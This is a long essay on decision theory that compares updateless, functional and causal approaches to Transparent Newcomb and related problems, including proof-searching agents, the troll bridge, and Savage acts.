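### Four policies for a transparent box

In *Transparent Newcomb*, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The small box contains $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the big box if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full, and otherwise leaves it empty. The rule specifies a full box because the agent's choice can depend on what it sees. If the predictor just forecast what the agent will do, an agent could make every forecast wrong by taking both boxes when the big box was full and only the big box when it was empty.

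There are two possible observations and two options, so there are four policies.

| Policy | Perfect predictor | 99% predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| One if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Both if full, one if empty | $0 | $10,010 |
| Always take both boxes | $1,000 | $11,000 |

With the 99% predictor, the best policy is to take one box if the big box is full and both if it is empty. The agent then gets $1,000,000 with probability 0.99 and $1,000 with probability 0.01. With a perfect predictor, this policy ties with always taking one box, because the big box is always full under either policy.

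If the predictor is perfect, an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the big box full never sees it full. Its policy must still cover that observation, because the predictor predicts the agent's choice by working out what A returns on the input "the big box is full". A program can process this input even when the box is empty. Soares and Fallenstein say the agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is making a real observation or is part of someone's prediction.

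Schwarz objects that an agent that can see the million in the box knows that taking both boxes will pay $1,001,000 and taking one will pay $1,000,000. Evidential decision theorists also take both boxes here, since the agent already knows the contents and its choice gives it no further evidence about them.

Updateless decision theorists reply that an agent should do what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In counterfactual mugging, as noted on LessWrong, causal and evidential agents refuse to pay after seeing heads but would agree to pay if asked early enough, so they have a reason to rewrite themselves before they reach the problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents that use several versions of updateless decision theory would keep their properties over time. But Schwarz's objection is about an agent that has already reached the problem,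 and a critic can agree that being someone who leaves $1,000 behind is advantageous without agreeing that leaving it is rational.

The reply is harder to accept if the predictor uses a digit of π instead of a coin, because the agent then pays because of a case that is mathematically impossible, not just one that didn't happen. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Abram Demski (2021) has reservations about being updateless about logic, but still considers it the best hope for problems like Transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging.

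### Policies compared with Savage acts

A policy looks a lot like a Savage act. Savage's agent must rank every function from states to consequences, and an updateless agent similarly starts with every function from observations to options. With n observations and k options, there are kⁿ policies.

Policies don't contain the contradictions that Savage acts do, because a programmer can write any policy as a lookup table. An agent can easily follow the constant policy "always take one box", but nobody can deliver the constant act that pays $1,000,000 whatever the box contains. Splicing two policies also creates no contradiction. For example, the best policy in the table follows "always take one box" when the big box is full and "always take both boxes" when it is empty.

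When the states are "full" and "empty", the four policies are the same four coherent acts as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, though in that problem only a helper who could see into the box could carry out two of them. Savage's agent gives "full" the same probability under every policy, so it ranks "always take both boxes" first. With the 99% predictor, an updateless agent gives "full" a probability of 0.99 if the policy is to take one box after seeing that the box is full, and 0.01 if the policy is to take both boxes in that case.

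If we instead treat the observations as states and the agent's choices as consequences, every policy is an act, but the ranking can break Savage's sure-thing principle. In the coin example, the agent does better to choose the same amount after heads as it would after tails, whether that is $10 or $20. The ranking of two policies that differ only after heads therefore depends on the choice they share after tails, which Savage's principle forbids. This dependence is sensible here because the payment depends on the whole policy.

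A programmer could write a program for any of the four policies, but A computes only one. Suppose A takes one box if the big box is full and both if it is empty. A program that always takes both boxes isn't A, so when the agent ranks the other three policies, it is again supposing something impossible.

If a state records A's whole policy and the contents of the big box, there are eight states and 4⁸ = 65,536 Savage acts, only one of which is coherent. Like a functional agent, an updateless agent doesn't have to rank these acts, because it needs only one supposition for each policy.

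McAllister limits the ranking to policies that the algorithm "may (for all it knows)" be implementing. Once the agent has worked out what A returns on every input, it therefore has only one policy left to rank. Soares, as quoted on LessWrong, says that Dai hopes to get the probabilities by conditioning on A's output under uncertainty about mathematics, instead of cutting arrows in a graph as functional decision theorists do. If so, a policy that the agent knows A doesn't compute has probability zero, so its value is undefined, as in Jeffrey–Bolker theory.

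A ranking of policies also reveals little about an agent's beliefs. In Transparent Newcomb, the four policies have the same ranking for any accuracy above 50.05% and below 100%. To learn more, we would need the agent to rank more policies. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) treats policies as acts and gives axioms for ranking them, but the set to be ranked includes "oracle" policies, which depend on what would happen to each person under every possible decision. Real policies can depend only on characteristics the decision maker can observe, so the agent has to rank policies that nobody could use, much as Savage's agent has to rank acts that nobody could perform.

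### Searching for proofs

Proofs could replace Dai's unspecified mathematical intuition. LessWrong's *Ambient Decision Theory* lists early versions of this idea in posts by Vladimir Nesov and the user cousin_it. In Soares and Fallenstein's short version, the agent has a description of its own algorithm A and of a world program that contains A.

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst, and start with the best.
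2. For each option a, check whether Peano arithmetic proves "if A returns a, the world yields this outcome".
3. Return the first option for which there is such a proof. If there is none, move on to the next outcome.
4. If no outcome works, return the option that comes first in alphabetical order.

The options can be single actions or whole policies. The agent doesn't have to find its copies in the world or draw a graph, because a proof that connects A's output to the outcome already accounts for the copies. No real computer could run this search, since it would need a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell when no proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not write practical software.

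One example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. The agent gets 3 if it defects while the copy cooperates, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 if it cooperates while the copy defects. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to a given payoff, starting with 3. Because the copy makes the same choice as the agent, cooperating leads to 2 and defecting leads to 1. Neither action provably leads to 3, so the agent moves on to 2. It finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates.

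However, "if A cooperates, the outcome is 3" may be provable even if the outcome would really be 2. In ordinary logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. If arithmetic can refute "A cooperates", it can prove that cooperating leads to 3, or to anything else. Such proofs are called *spurious*, and they bring back the difficulty with vacuism, the view that every conditional with an impossible if-clause is true.

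Soares and Fallenstein show how this can make the search pick a worse option. Suppose High leads to an outcome of 3, Medium to 2 and Low to 1, and an algorithm always returns Low whatever its input. We search for the option that would be best for this algorithm. It is easy to prove in arithmetic that the algorithm doesn't return Medium, so we can also prove "if it returns Medium, the outcome is 3". If the search considers Medium before High, it will pick Medium. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what such an algorithm should choose, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

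### Why the agent can analyze itself

The search does better when A is the search itself, applied to a description of the world and of A. Soares and Fallenstein credit the argument to Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014).

Suppose arithmetic proved that A doesn't return Medium. It would then also prove "if A returns Medium, the outcome is 3", and the search would find this proof while looking for an option that leads to 3. If the search then returned Medium, arithmetic would have proved something false, which can't happen if its proofs are reliable. The only alternative is that the search had already found a proof that some other option, such as High, leads to 3. In that case A returns High, so the if-clause of "if A returns High, the outcome is 3" is true and the agent gets 3.

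So a spurious proof can exist only if the agent gets the best outcome anyway. If the agent gets a worse outcome, arithmetic can't rule out any of its options, so the conditionals it finds don't depend on a refuted if-clause. In both cases, the agent gets the best outcome that it can prove one of its options leads to.

Some versions of the theory turn this into an explicit *chicken rule*: if the agent can prove that it won't take an option, it takes that option immediately. A consistent agent never has to act on the rule, because having the rule prevents such proofs. Benson-Tilsen calls this "playing chicken with the universe" and proves that, for a class of simple agents, only this rule guarantees the best behavior.

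When A analyzes itself, all but one of its suppositions about its output are still impossible. It can use them because it can't prove which ones they are. This helps an agent that is still deciding, but not one that already knows what A returns, or an outsider who wants to know whether A chose well.

### Chance and unprovable outcomes

The search also needs a proof that an option leads to a definite outcome. With a 99% predictor, one-boxing may yield $1,000,000 or nothing, so no such proof exists for either option. The search fails for every amount, and the agent picks the option whose name comes first alphabetically. It takes one box if the options are called "one-box" and "two-box", but takes both if they are called "both" and "one".

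The agent could maximize expected utility given that A returns a, instead of looking for proofs. But Soares and Fallenstein point out that this brings back the problem of options with probability zero.

Outcomes can also be unprovable when no chance is involved. If another agent is searching for proofs about what A will do, that agent's actions may depend on facts that Peano arithmetic can't settle, and A's own search for proofs may then find nothing.

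Even when all the proofs exist, the agent can do badly. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Because the human knows that the agent can predict people perfectly, the human writes 9. The agent predicts this and can prove that writing 1 earns it $1 while every other number earns it nothing, so it writes 1 and the human gets $9.

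### The troll bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski describes a problem, based mostly on results by Sam Eisenstat, where the agent's proofs are valid but it seems to misjudge the option it rejects. The agent can cross a bridge and get 10, or wade through a stream and get 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Peano arithmetic is presumably consistent, so crossing would be safe.

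The agent takes whichever option has the highest payoff it can prove. Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose arithmetic proves X, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing leads to a better payoff than −10.
3. Arithmetic has then proved two different payoffs for something the agent does, so it is inconsistent.
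4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if arithmetic proves X, then X is true.

*Löb's theorem* is the result in logic that whenever arithmetic proves "if X is provable, then X is true", it also proves X. Arithmetic therefore proves that crossing leads to −10, so the agent wades through the stream.

Demski doesn't blame this agent for staying off the bridge, because it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. But that should leave the agent unsure whether the bridge would explode, and it is certain instead. It also reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing. Demski compares it to a chess player who avoids a move only because it looks insane, when the move looks insane only because the player avoids it. A reader replied that the reasoning seems sane, since such an agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea,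 and it could prove that only if its logic were inconsistent. Demski agreed that it wasn't obviously pathological.

A version with probabilities makes the mistake clearer. The agent now maximizes expected utility, except that it crosses if it assigns crossing probability zero (a chicken rule). The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. Löb's theorem again makes the agent certain that crossing would end in an explosion. It would turn down a likely gain of 10 even if an explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001. In another version, an agent learns from repeated crossings, gaining 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing.

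The troll exploits the chicken rule, which was meant to keep out spurious proofs. Another proposal is to trust a conditional if its proof is much shorter than the proof of the opposite conclusion. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against this with a similar problem, in which the agent gets 5 for the safe option. For the other option, it gets 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't.

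### Counterfactual beliefs without a correct answer

In response, Demski suggests that beliefs about what would happen if an agent acted differently are subjective, like beliefs about the chance of rain. The axioms of probability don't determine how likely rain is, but they rule out incoherent beliefs, such as giving both "rain" and "no rain" a probability of 0.8. Demski suggests looking for similar coherence conditions on beliefs about what would happen if an agent acted differently, instead of the one correct way to suppose an impossible output.

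The weakest condition is that when an agent believes Y would be true if X were true, and X is true, Y must be true. The agent can test such a belief by making X true. If X is false, the condition allows almost any belief about what would have followed.

This blocks the troll bridge argument at step 2, which assumed that the agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing leads to a better payoff. An agent with separate counterfactual beliefs can cross because it believes that crossing would go well, even if it has proved X. The troll doesn't punish crossing for this reason, so the bridge stays up, and the argument no longer shows that X is true whenever it is provable.

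Demski thinks this condition is too weak, partly because of what happens in repeated plays of Newcomb's problem. An agent that takes one box and finds $1,000,000 must accept that one-boxing paid that much in this round, but it can go on believing that two-boxing would have paid $1,001,000. As long as it keeps taking one box, nothing it sees will correct that belief.

Demski's stronger condition is that what an agent expects to get if it took an option should equal what it expects to get on learning that it takes that option. According to Demski, an agent that violates this condition can be *Dutch-booked*, which means someone can sell it a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. But if the two expectations were equal by definition, the troll bridge argument would work again. Demski therefore wants them to be equal in real situations but able to differ in hypothetical ones, such as the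 one in step 1. In 2021, Demski had not yet constructed a theory that does this.

### Coherence conditions on the own-output table

We can apply Demski's conditions to the own-output table for the 99% predictor, although they aren't about Savage acts. The weak condition fixes the payoffs that are consistent with A's output. If A returns two-box, the entry for two-boxing must be what the agent actually gets, which is $1,001,000 if the box is full and $1,000 if it is empty. In the two states where A returns one-box, the entry for two-boxing could be any of the four amounts. So 4² = 16 of the 256 acts could represent two-boxing, and 16 could represent one-boxing. An agent that holds the box's contents fixed and an agent that holds the predictor's accuracy fixed are both coherent.

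The stronger condition rules one of them out. Given the news that it takes both boxes, the agent expects $11,000. If it is unsure what A returns, the entries for two-boxing must therefore average $11,000 in the states where A returns one-box, just as they do in the states where A returns two-box. Let x be the entry for "A returns one-box, full" and y the entry for "A returns one-box, empty". The box is full with probability 0.99 if A returns one-box, so we need

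0.99x + 0.01y = $11,000.

| What stays fixed | x | y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $991,000 |
| Predictor's accuracy | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

Only the agent that holds the predictor's accuracy fixed satisfies the condition. If we fill in the one-boxing row the same way, Savage's formula gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, with the same probabilities for both. The formula ranks two-boxing higher only if we hold the boxes' contents fixed when we fill in the impossible cells.

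The condition doesn't help an agent that is certain A returns one-box, because the agent's expectation conditional on taking both boxes is then undefined. The condition also applies only to acts that represent options. The act that pays $1,001,000 in all four states doesn't represent one, because the agent wouldn't get that payoff in every state under any supposition about A's output. Savage's theorem requires a ranking of this act, and coherent counterfactual beliefs don't supply it.

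## Supposing something possible instead

A fixed algorithm can return only what it does return, but the agent could have been running a different algorithm. Some decision theorists therefore replace "A returns two-box" with a supposition that could be true. They disagree about what should change if A stays the same, and none of their proposals eliminates every contradictory act.

### Whichever algorithm the agent runs

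Schwarz doesn't see why a functional agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes both boxes in this problem". Some possible agents do take both boxes, so this could be true. Those agents may not follow functional decision theory, but Schwarz doesn't think that matters.

Kocurek explains the difference as two readings of "my algorithm". Suppose 7 has won a lottery and someone says "the winning number could have been 12". The sentence is true if "the winning number" means whichever number wins, but false if it is a name for 7, since 7 could not have been 12. Similarly, on a *rigid* reading of "my algorithm", the phrase always refers to A, the algorithm the agent actually runs. On a *non-rigid* reading, it refers, in each possible world, to whichever algorithm the agent runs there. If A returns one-box, "my algorithm returns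 two-box" is impossible on the rigid reading and false but possible on the non-rigid one.

On the non-rigid reading, the agent's program varies, while arithmetic and the output of every program stay fixed. Kocurek thinks this is arguably enough to give the verdicts functional decision theorists want. If the agent's algorithm had returned two-box, a predictor who had studied it would probably have forecast two-boxing.

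The value of two-boxing depends on when the agent came to run B, a program that returns two-box. If the agent was already running B when the predictor examined it, the opaque box is probably empty and two-boxing is worth $11,000. If someone replaced A with B after the forecast, the box is full with probability 0.99 and two-boxing is worth $991,000. Functional and causal decision theorists still disagree, but only about which possible past to imagine. The functional decision theorist needs the earlier change, and the causal decision theorist will prefer the later one because it leaves the past unchanged.

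On the non-rigid reading, the supposition also changes fewer other agents. In Schwarz's example about having children, your father used the same theory as you, so supposing that the theory gave a different answer meant supposing that you might not exist. If you suppose only that *you* are a different kind of agent, your father's choice stays the same, and you no longer have a reason to make yourself miserable. But an exact copy in the next room then stays the same too. If you ran B, your copy could still be running A, and you would collect $1,001,000 by defecting while it cooperated. To recommend cooperation, a functional decision theorist has to hold fixed that the copy runs whatever you run.

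### When the two readings coincide

Kocurek also states a condition under which the readings give the same results, called *Counterfactual Robustness*. Let M stand for whichever algorithm the agent runs. For every option a, the condition requires

P(M = A ‖ M returns a) = P(M = A ‖ A returns a) = 1.

In words, the agent remains certain that it runs A, whether it supposes that its algorithm returns a or that A does. The readings then coincide for the following reason:

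1. Suppose that M returns two-box. The agent is still certain that M is A, so it is certain that A returns two-box.
2. Suppose instead that A returns two-box. The agent is still certain that M is A, so it is certain that M returns two-box.
3. Each supposition makes the other certain. Kocurek assumes that two such suppositions give every proposition the same probability, so it makes no difference which one the agent uses.

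An agent that satisfies the condition therefore still has to reason about counterpossibles. Kocurek thinks people rarely satisfy it, because they don't know which function describes their decision-making, and their calculations should reflect that uncertainty. Exceptions may include someone who has learned their algorithm from years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or a decision theorist who is certain to follow a favorite theory whatever it recommends. The condition may be more reasonable for artificial agents that can read their own source code, the kind of agent functional decision theory was originally meant for.

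However, an agent that has read its own code may not satisfy Counterfactual Robustness, which requires it to remain certain that it runs A even when it supposes that its algorithm returned two-box. Someone who is certain that 7 won the lottery can still say that if the winning number had been even, it would not have been 7. Similarly, the agent can think that if its algorithm had returned two-box, it would have been running something other than A. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares assume the certainty survives the supposition without explaining why.

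### Source code that depends on the policy

In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor applies a similar idea to a robot that has read its own code. The robot learns that its code is A and then does X. Later it runs A and confirms that A returns X, but it remembers feeling that it could have done Y. A world in which it read A and then did Y would be contradictory. Taylor answers that if the robot's policy had been to do Y on reading A, its code would have been different, and it would not have read A.

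We can apply this to Newcomb's problem by letting the agent read a printout of its code before it chooses. Its policy specifies what to do if the printout shows program A and what to do if it shows anything else. Let A take one box in both cases, and let the predictor be right about the agent's choice 99% of the time.

| If the printout shows A | If it shows other code | What the agent reads | What it takes | Expected payoff |
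|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | A | One box | $990,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | Other code | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | Other code | One box | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | Other code | Both boxes | $11,000 |

Every policy has a value, although no agent in the table reads A and then takes both boxes. An agent with the third policy would take both boxes if it read A, but its code isn't A, so it never reads A.

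This approach requires us to give up the assumption that an agent's observations depend only on its past actions. Here, the printout depends on how the agent would respond to it. Taylor accepts this and notes that it makes problems harder to analyze.

In the comments on the post, Demski objected that this only moves the contradiction further back, since different code might not fit with how the programmers wrote it. Taylor replied that the programmers would have written different code, and that the difference would eventually come from different random events, initial conditions or laws of physics.

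Demski then worried that such a world might be too different from ours to be a good guide. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which always yields 10, and going right, which yields 5. Its program has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, the agent has to imagine having a program that goes right despite this experience. Worlds with such programs may be unusual in other ways. For example, going right might usually yield 100 there.

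The agent might then never learn to go left consistently. Demski imagines a series of programs with built-in exceptions, where the Nth program goes right once it has had at least N turns and has gone right in at most 1/N of them. If a tenth of these programs exist in unusually rewarding worlds, the series probably reaches one that does by about N = 10. Whenever the agent has gone left more than 90% of the time, it notices that this program would now go right, and it goes right too in the hope of being in the rewarding world.

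Taylor answered that the alternative is stranger. Imagining that a quantity-maximizing program goes right means imagining that going right maximizes that quantity, that the program maximizes something else, or that it isn't a maximizer. Holding the program fixed leaves only the first option, which is the hardest to believe when left is obviously better. Demski found the idea more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail in the left-right example.

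The theory also doesn't specify which other program the agent would have had. One reader suggested a program like A except that it returns Y in this situation, and Taylor agreed that this was one way to do it. But Taylor had warned that an agent could be punished in a troll bridge problem for imagining special cases inserted into its code. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* raises the same question about functional decision theory. If functional decision theory recommended two-boxing, it might have a single exception for this input, or it might evaluate alternatives differently in every problem. Taylor later concluded that policy-dependent source code works less well than the post had suggested.

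### No fact about the option not taken

Taylor's post also considers *counterfactual nonrealism*, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Before choosing, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so it can use ordinary if-then statements such as "if I take both boxes, I get $1,000". The proof-searching agents used such statements, but an agent can't learn anything about an option from them once it knows it won't take that option.

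Taylor's main objection is that whether an option still seems possible would then depend on who is asking, which makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice. Demski doubted that nonrealists should rely on if-then statements at all, and suggested conditional probabilities instead. Demski also pointed out that it is hard to be a consistent nonrealist, because if we describe an agent as a function from observations to actions, we have already said what it would do if it saw things it never sees.

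While an agent doesn't know which output A returns, it can value each option by conditioning on the corresponding output, but this works less well as the agent becomes more certain. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant considers an agent that chooses between 5 and 10 using a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. The agent might never learn to take the 10. If it expects something bad to happen when it takes the 10, it takes the 5 and doesn't find out that it was wrong. The less likely it is to take the 10, the less it learns from experience about doing so, and at probability zero the conditional value is undefined. We could make the agent occasionally choose at random, but it would then learn only what happens when it chooses at random, and a predictor may not foresee random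 choices.

### Problems that take a procedure as input

In *Coherent care*, Demski varies the whole decision procedure. A *decision-point* consists of an agent's beliefs, values and available actions at some moment. A *decision procedure* is a function that takes a decision-point and returns an action. A *decision problem* is a possibly random function that takes a decision procedure and returns a utility and a world, where the world includes a record of what the agent did. Demski notes that Savage's theory doesn't require such a record.

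We can write Newcomb's problem as a function of this kind:

1. Ask the procedure whether it takes one box or both.
2. With probability 0.99, fill the opaque box if the answer was "one" and leave it empty if the answer was "both". Otherwise, do the reverse.
3. Ask the procedure again, and pay out whatever is in the boxes it takes.

A deterministic procedure gives the same answer both times. Putting in A gives a world where the agent takes one box, and putting in B gives a world where it takes both. Neither world contains a contradiction, because A still returns one-box when we put in B.

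In a problem in Demski's sense, the payoff can depend on a procedure's answers at several decision-points, but on nothing else about the procedure, such as its code. This rules out one of Schwarz's counterexamples, in which someone punishes agents just for using functional decision theory.

A decision procedure can conflict with the facts stipulated in a problem. Suppose a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Half of all people have the lesion, and we tell an agent that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have it. A causal decision theorist smokes, because smoking is harmless. But if everyone uses the causal procedure, everyone smokes, and only 50% of smokers have the lesion. The agent must then either disbelieve the statistics or think that they don't apply to people like itself.

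Demski calls a problem *calibrated* for a procedure if the beliefs we give the procedure match what happens when we put it into the problem. The lesion problem isn't calibrated for the causal procedure, and it seems unfair to give an agent false beliefs and then blame it for choosing badly. If a procedure would supposedly do badly in a problem but we can't put it into that problem, Demski usually counts this in the procedure's favor, though there may be exceptions.

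*Observation calibration*, one of two versions of calibration, requires the agent's beliefs after each observation to match the true probabilities given that observation, but requires nothing for observations with probability zero. Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor is therefore calibrated both for two-boxers, who never see the full box, and for one-boxers, who earn more. Demski concludes that updateless decision theory is optimal by this standard, but only if it comes with the right initial probabilities, which the problem doesn't supply.

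*Subjective-state calibration* also counts cases the predictor imagines, so an agent that seems to see a full box must allow that it may itself exist only in the predictor's imagination. Neal (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, arguing that a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, and that the participant couldn't tell whether it was the simulation. Causal decision theory then recommends taking one box.

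Suppose you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real participant, and you want the real participant to get the money even if you are the simulation. If you are the simulation, one-boxing puts $1,000,000 in the box. If you are real, two-boxing gains $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better in expectation by $500,000 − $500 = $499,500. But Neal recommends two-boxing for people facing realistic predictors that rely on statistics.

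You can be unsure which of the two you are without contradiction. But if the simulation is exact, the causal calculation is contradictory because it changes your choice while holding the other participant's fixed, as it did with the two copies.

### Whose choice is it?

Some people dispute that we should judge a theory by putting it into problems. Demski quotes David Lewis, who argued that decision theory should also advise partly rational agents who lack self-knowledge. Such an agent could face the lesion problem and still want to know whether to smoke. Demski replies that a designer has no reason to build in this lack of self-knowledge. Schwarz, replying to a reader, prefers to compare how theories do across a wide range of situations, however the agent got into them. He thinks selfish causal agents generally do better than functional ones by that standard.

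In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) also sides with the designers. He measures a decision theory by what would happen if we made a whole population follow it, for example through education. We can teach people a different theory without changing what any theory recommends, so what he supposes is possible too.

But an agent already facing the boxes isn't designing anything. Demski and Garrabrant say in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that an agent that is part of its world isn't given its environment as a function. The three-step program for Newcomb's problem has a slot for a procedure, but the agent is in a world that already contains A. To imagine B in A's place, it has to decide which parts of the world came from running A. A simulation of A clearly did, but a page of notes about A's habits may not have. Functional decision theorists face the same choice when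 they draw their graphs.

### Counting the acts again

On the non-rigid reading, a state in Newcomb's problem records the output of whichever algorithm the agent runs. There are still four states, but all of them are possible. Each state still fixes a single payoff, so 255 of the 256 Savage acts remain contradictory, including both options.

An agent that has read its code but hasn't worked out the output may still need impossible states. The non-rigid reading lets the agent suppose that it runs another program, but it doesn't model the agent's uncertainty about what its actual program outputs.

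If we choose between procedures, as Demski does, a procedure's output is part of the option, so we can leave it out of the state. The state only has to record whether the predictor is right.

| Procedure | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Returns one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Returns two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Both options are now coherent. If the predictor is right with probability 0.99 whichever procedure we choose, Savage's formula gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

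| What the state records | States | Impossible states | Acts | Coherent acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's output and the box | 4 | 2 | 256 | 1 |
| Output of whichever algorithm the agent runs, and the box | 4 | 0 | 256 | 1 |
| Whether the predictor is right | 2 | 0 | 16 | 4 |

The remaining 12 acts in the last row are contradictory because they break the rules of the game. For example, a player who only takes boxes can't get $1,000,000 when the predictor is wrong. These contradictions are less serious than the one in supposing that A returns something else, since a stranger could hand over the missing money. But Savage's theorem still needs some of these acts, because it requires constant acts, and every constant act is contradictory when no payoff is possible in both states.

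A causal decision theorist can accept this table for a designer who chooses the program before the predictor examines it, because that choice affects the forecast. But for an agent already in the room, the theorist will go back to the states "full" and "empty", where two-boxing dominates.

### Options that describe nothing

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) changes what an option is, starting from a problem about ordinary choices. Suppose you are deciding whether to eat a berry that is in fact a blueberry but, for all you know, could be poisonous. Although "I eat a blueberry" describes what you would do, treating it as your option makes your calculation ignore the risk of poison. Even "I raise my arm" assumes that your arm isn't paralyzed. But a description that assumes less may not distinguish between options such as the thousands of slightly different ways a marksman can hold a rifle.

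Schwarz's solution comes from robotics. A robot chooses between motor commands, and it can learn that a certain command moves it left 80% of the time and leaves it in place otherwise. Schwarz gives each such command, or the corresponding mental state in a person, its own *option proposition*. This is just a label that the agent can assign probabilities to. It describes nothing in the world, not even the command, so it is logically independent of every ordinary proposition. The agent learns what usually follows from each option by choosing it and seeing what happens.

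We can also turn option propositions into Savage acts. If the agent is certain what each proposition would lead to in each state, we can write those consequences in a row. In Newcomb's problem, let X₁ be the option proposition that normally leads to taking one box, and X₂ the one that normally leads to taking both. With the states "full" and "empty", X₁ and X₂ give the two rows of the original table.

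With own-output states, X₂ is logically independent of the state "A returns one-box, full". But "the agent takes both boxes" still contradicts that state, as long as the machine always carries out what A returns. So choosing X₂ in that state would lead to one box and $1,000,000, just like choosing X₁. Both options become the same coherent act, "do whatever A returns". To tell them apart, the agent has to believe that choosing X₂ could make the machine take both boxes even though A returns one-box. Schwarz suggests that his model might explain why people think of their choices as interventions from outside the natural order, but leaves open whether they are right.

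His account of what an agent can do is more helpful. Roughly, he counts a decision as available if the agent would make it with different beliefs or desires. Beliefs and desires are part of A's input, and A can return two-box on some other input without contradicting arithmetic. Two-boxing can therefore be available to an agent whose algorithm returns one-box on its actual input.

However, Schwarz limits his theory to agents with full control over their decisions, and may also have to exclude agents that merely suspect they lack it. Suppose you think a demon might strike you down if it detects that you are about to decide to turn left. The strike would prevent the decision, so the probability of being struck, given that you decide to turn left, is zero. The theory then gives you no reason to avoid turning left, although you have one. An agent that has already seen A return one-box on its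 present input may similarly doubt its control.

Option propositions also don't determine how likely the box is to be full if the agent chooses X₂. The agent's experience doesn't determine this either, as in the repeated Newcomb problems.
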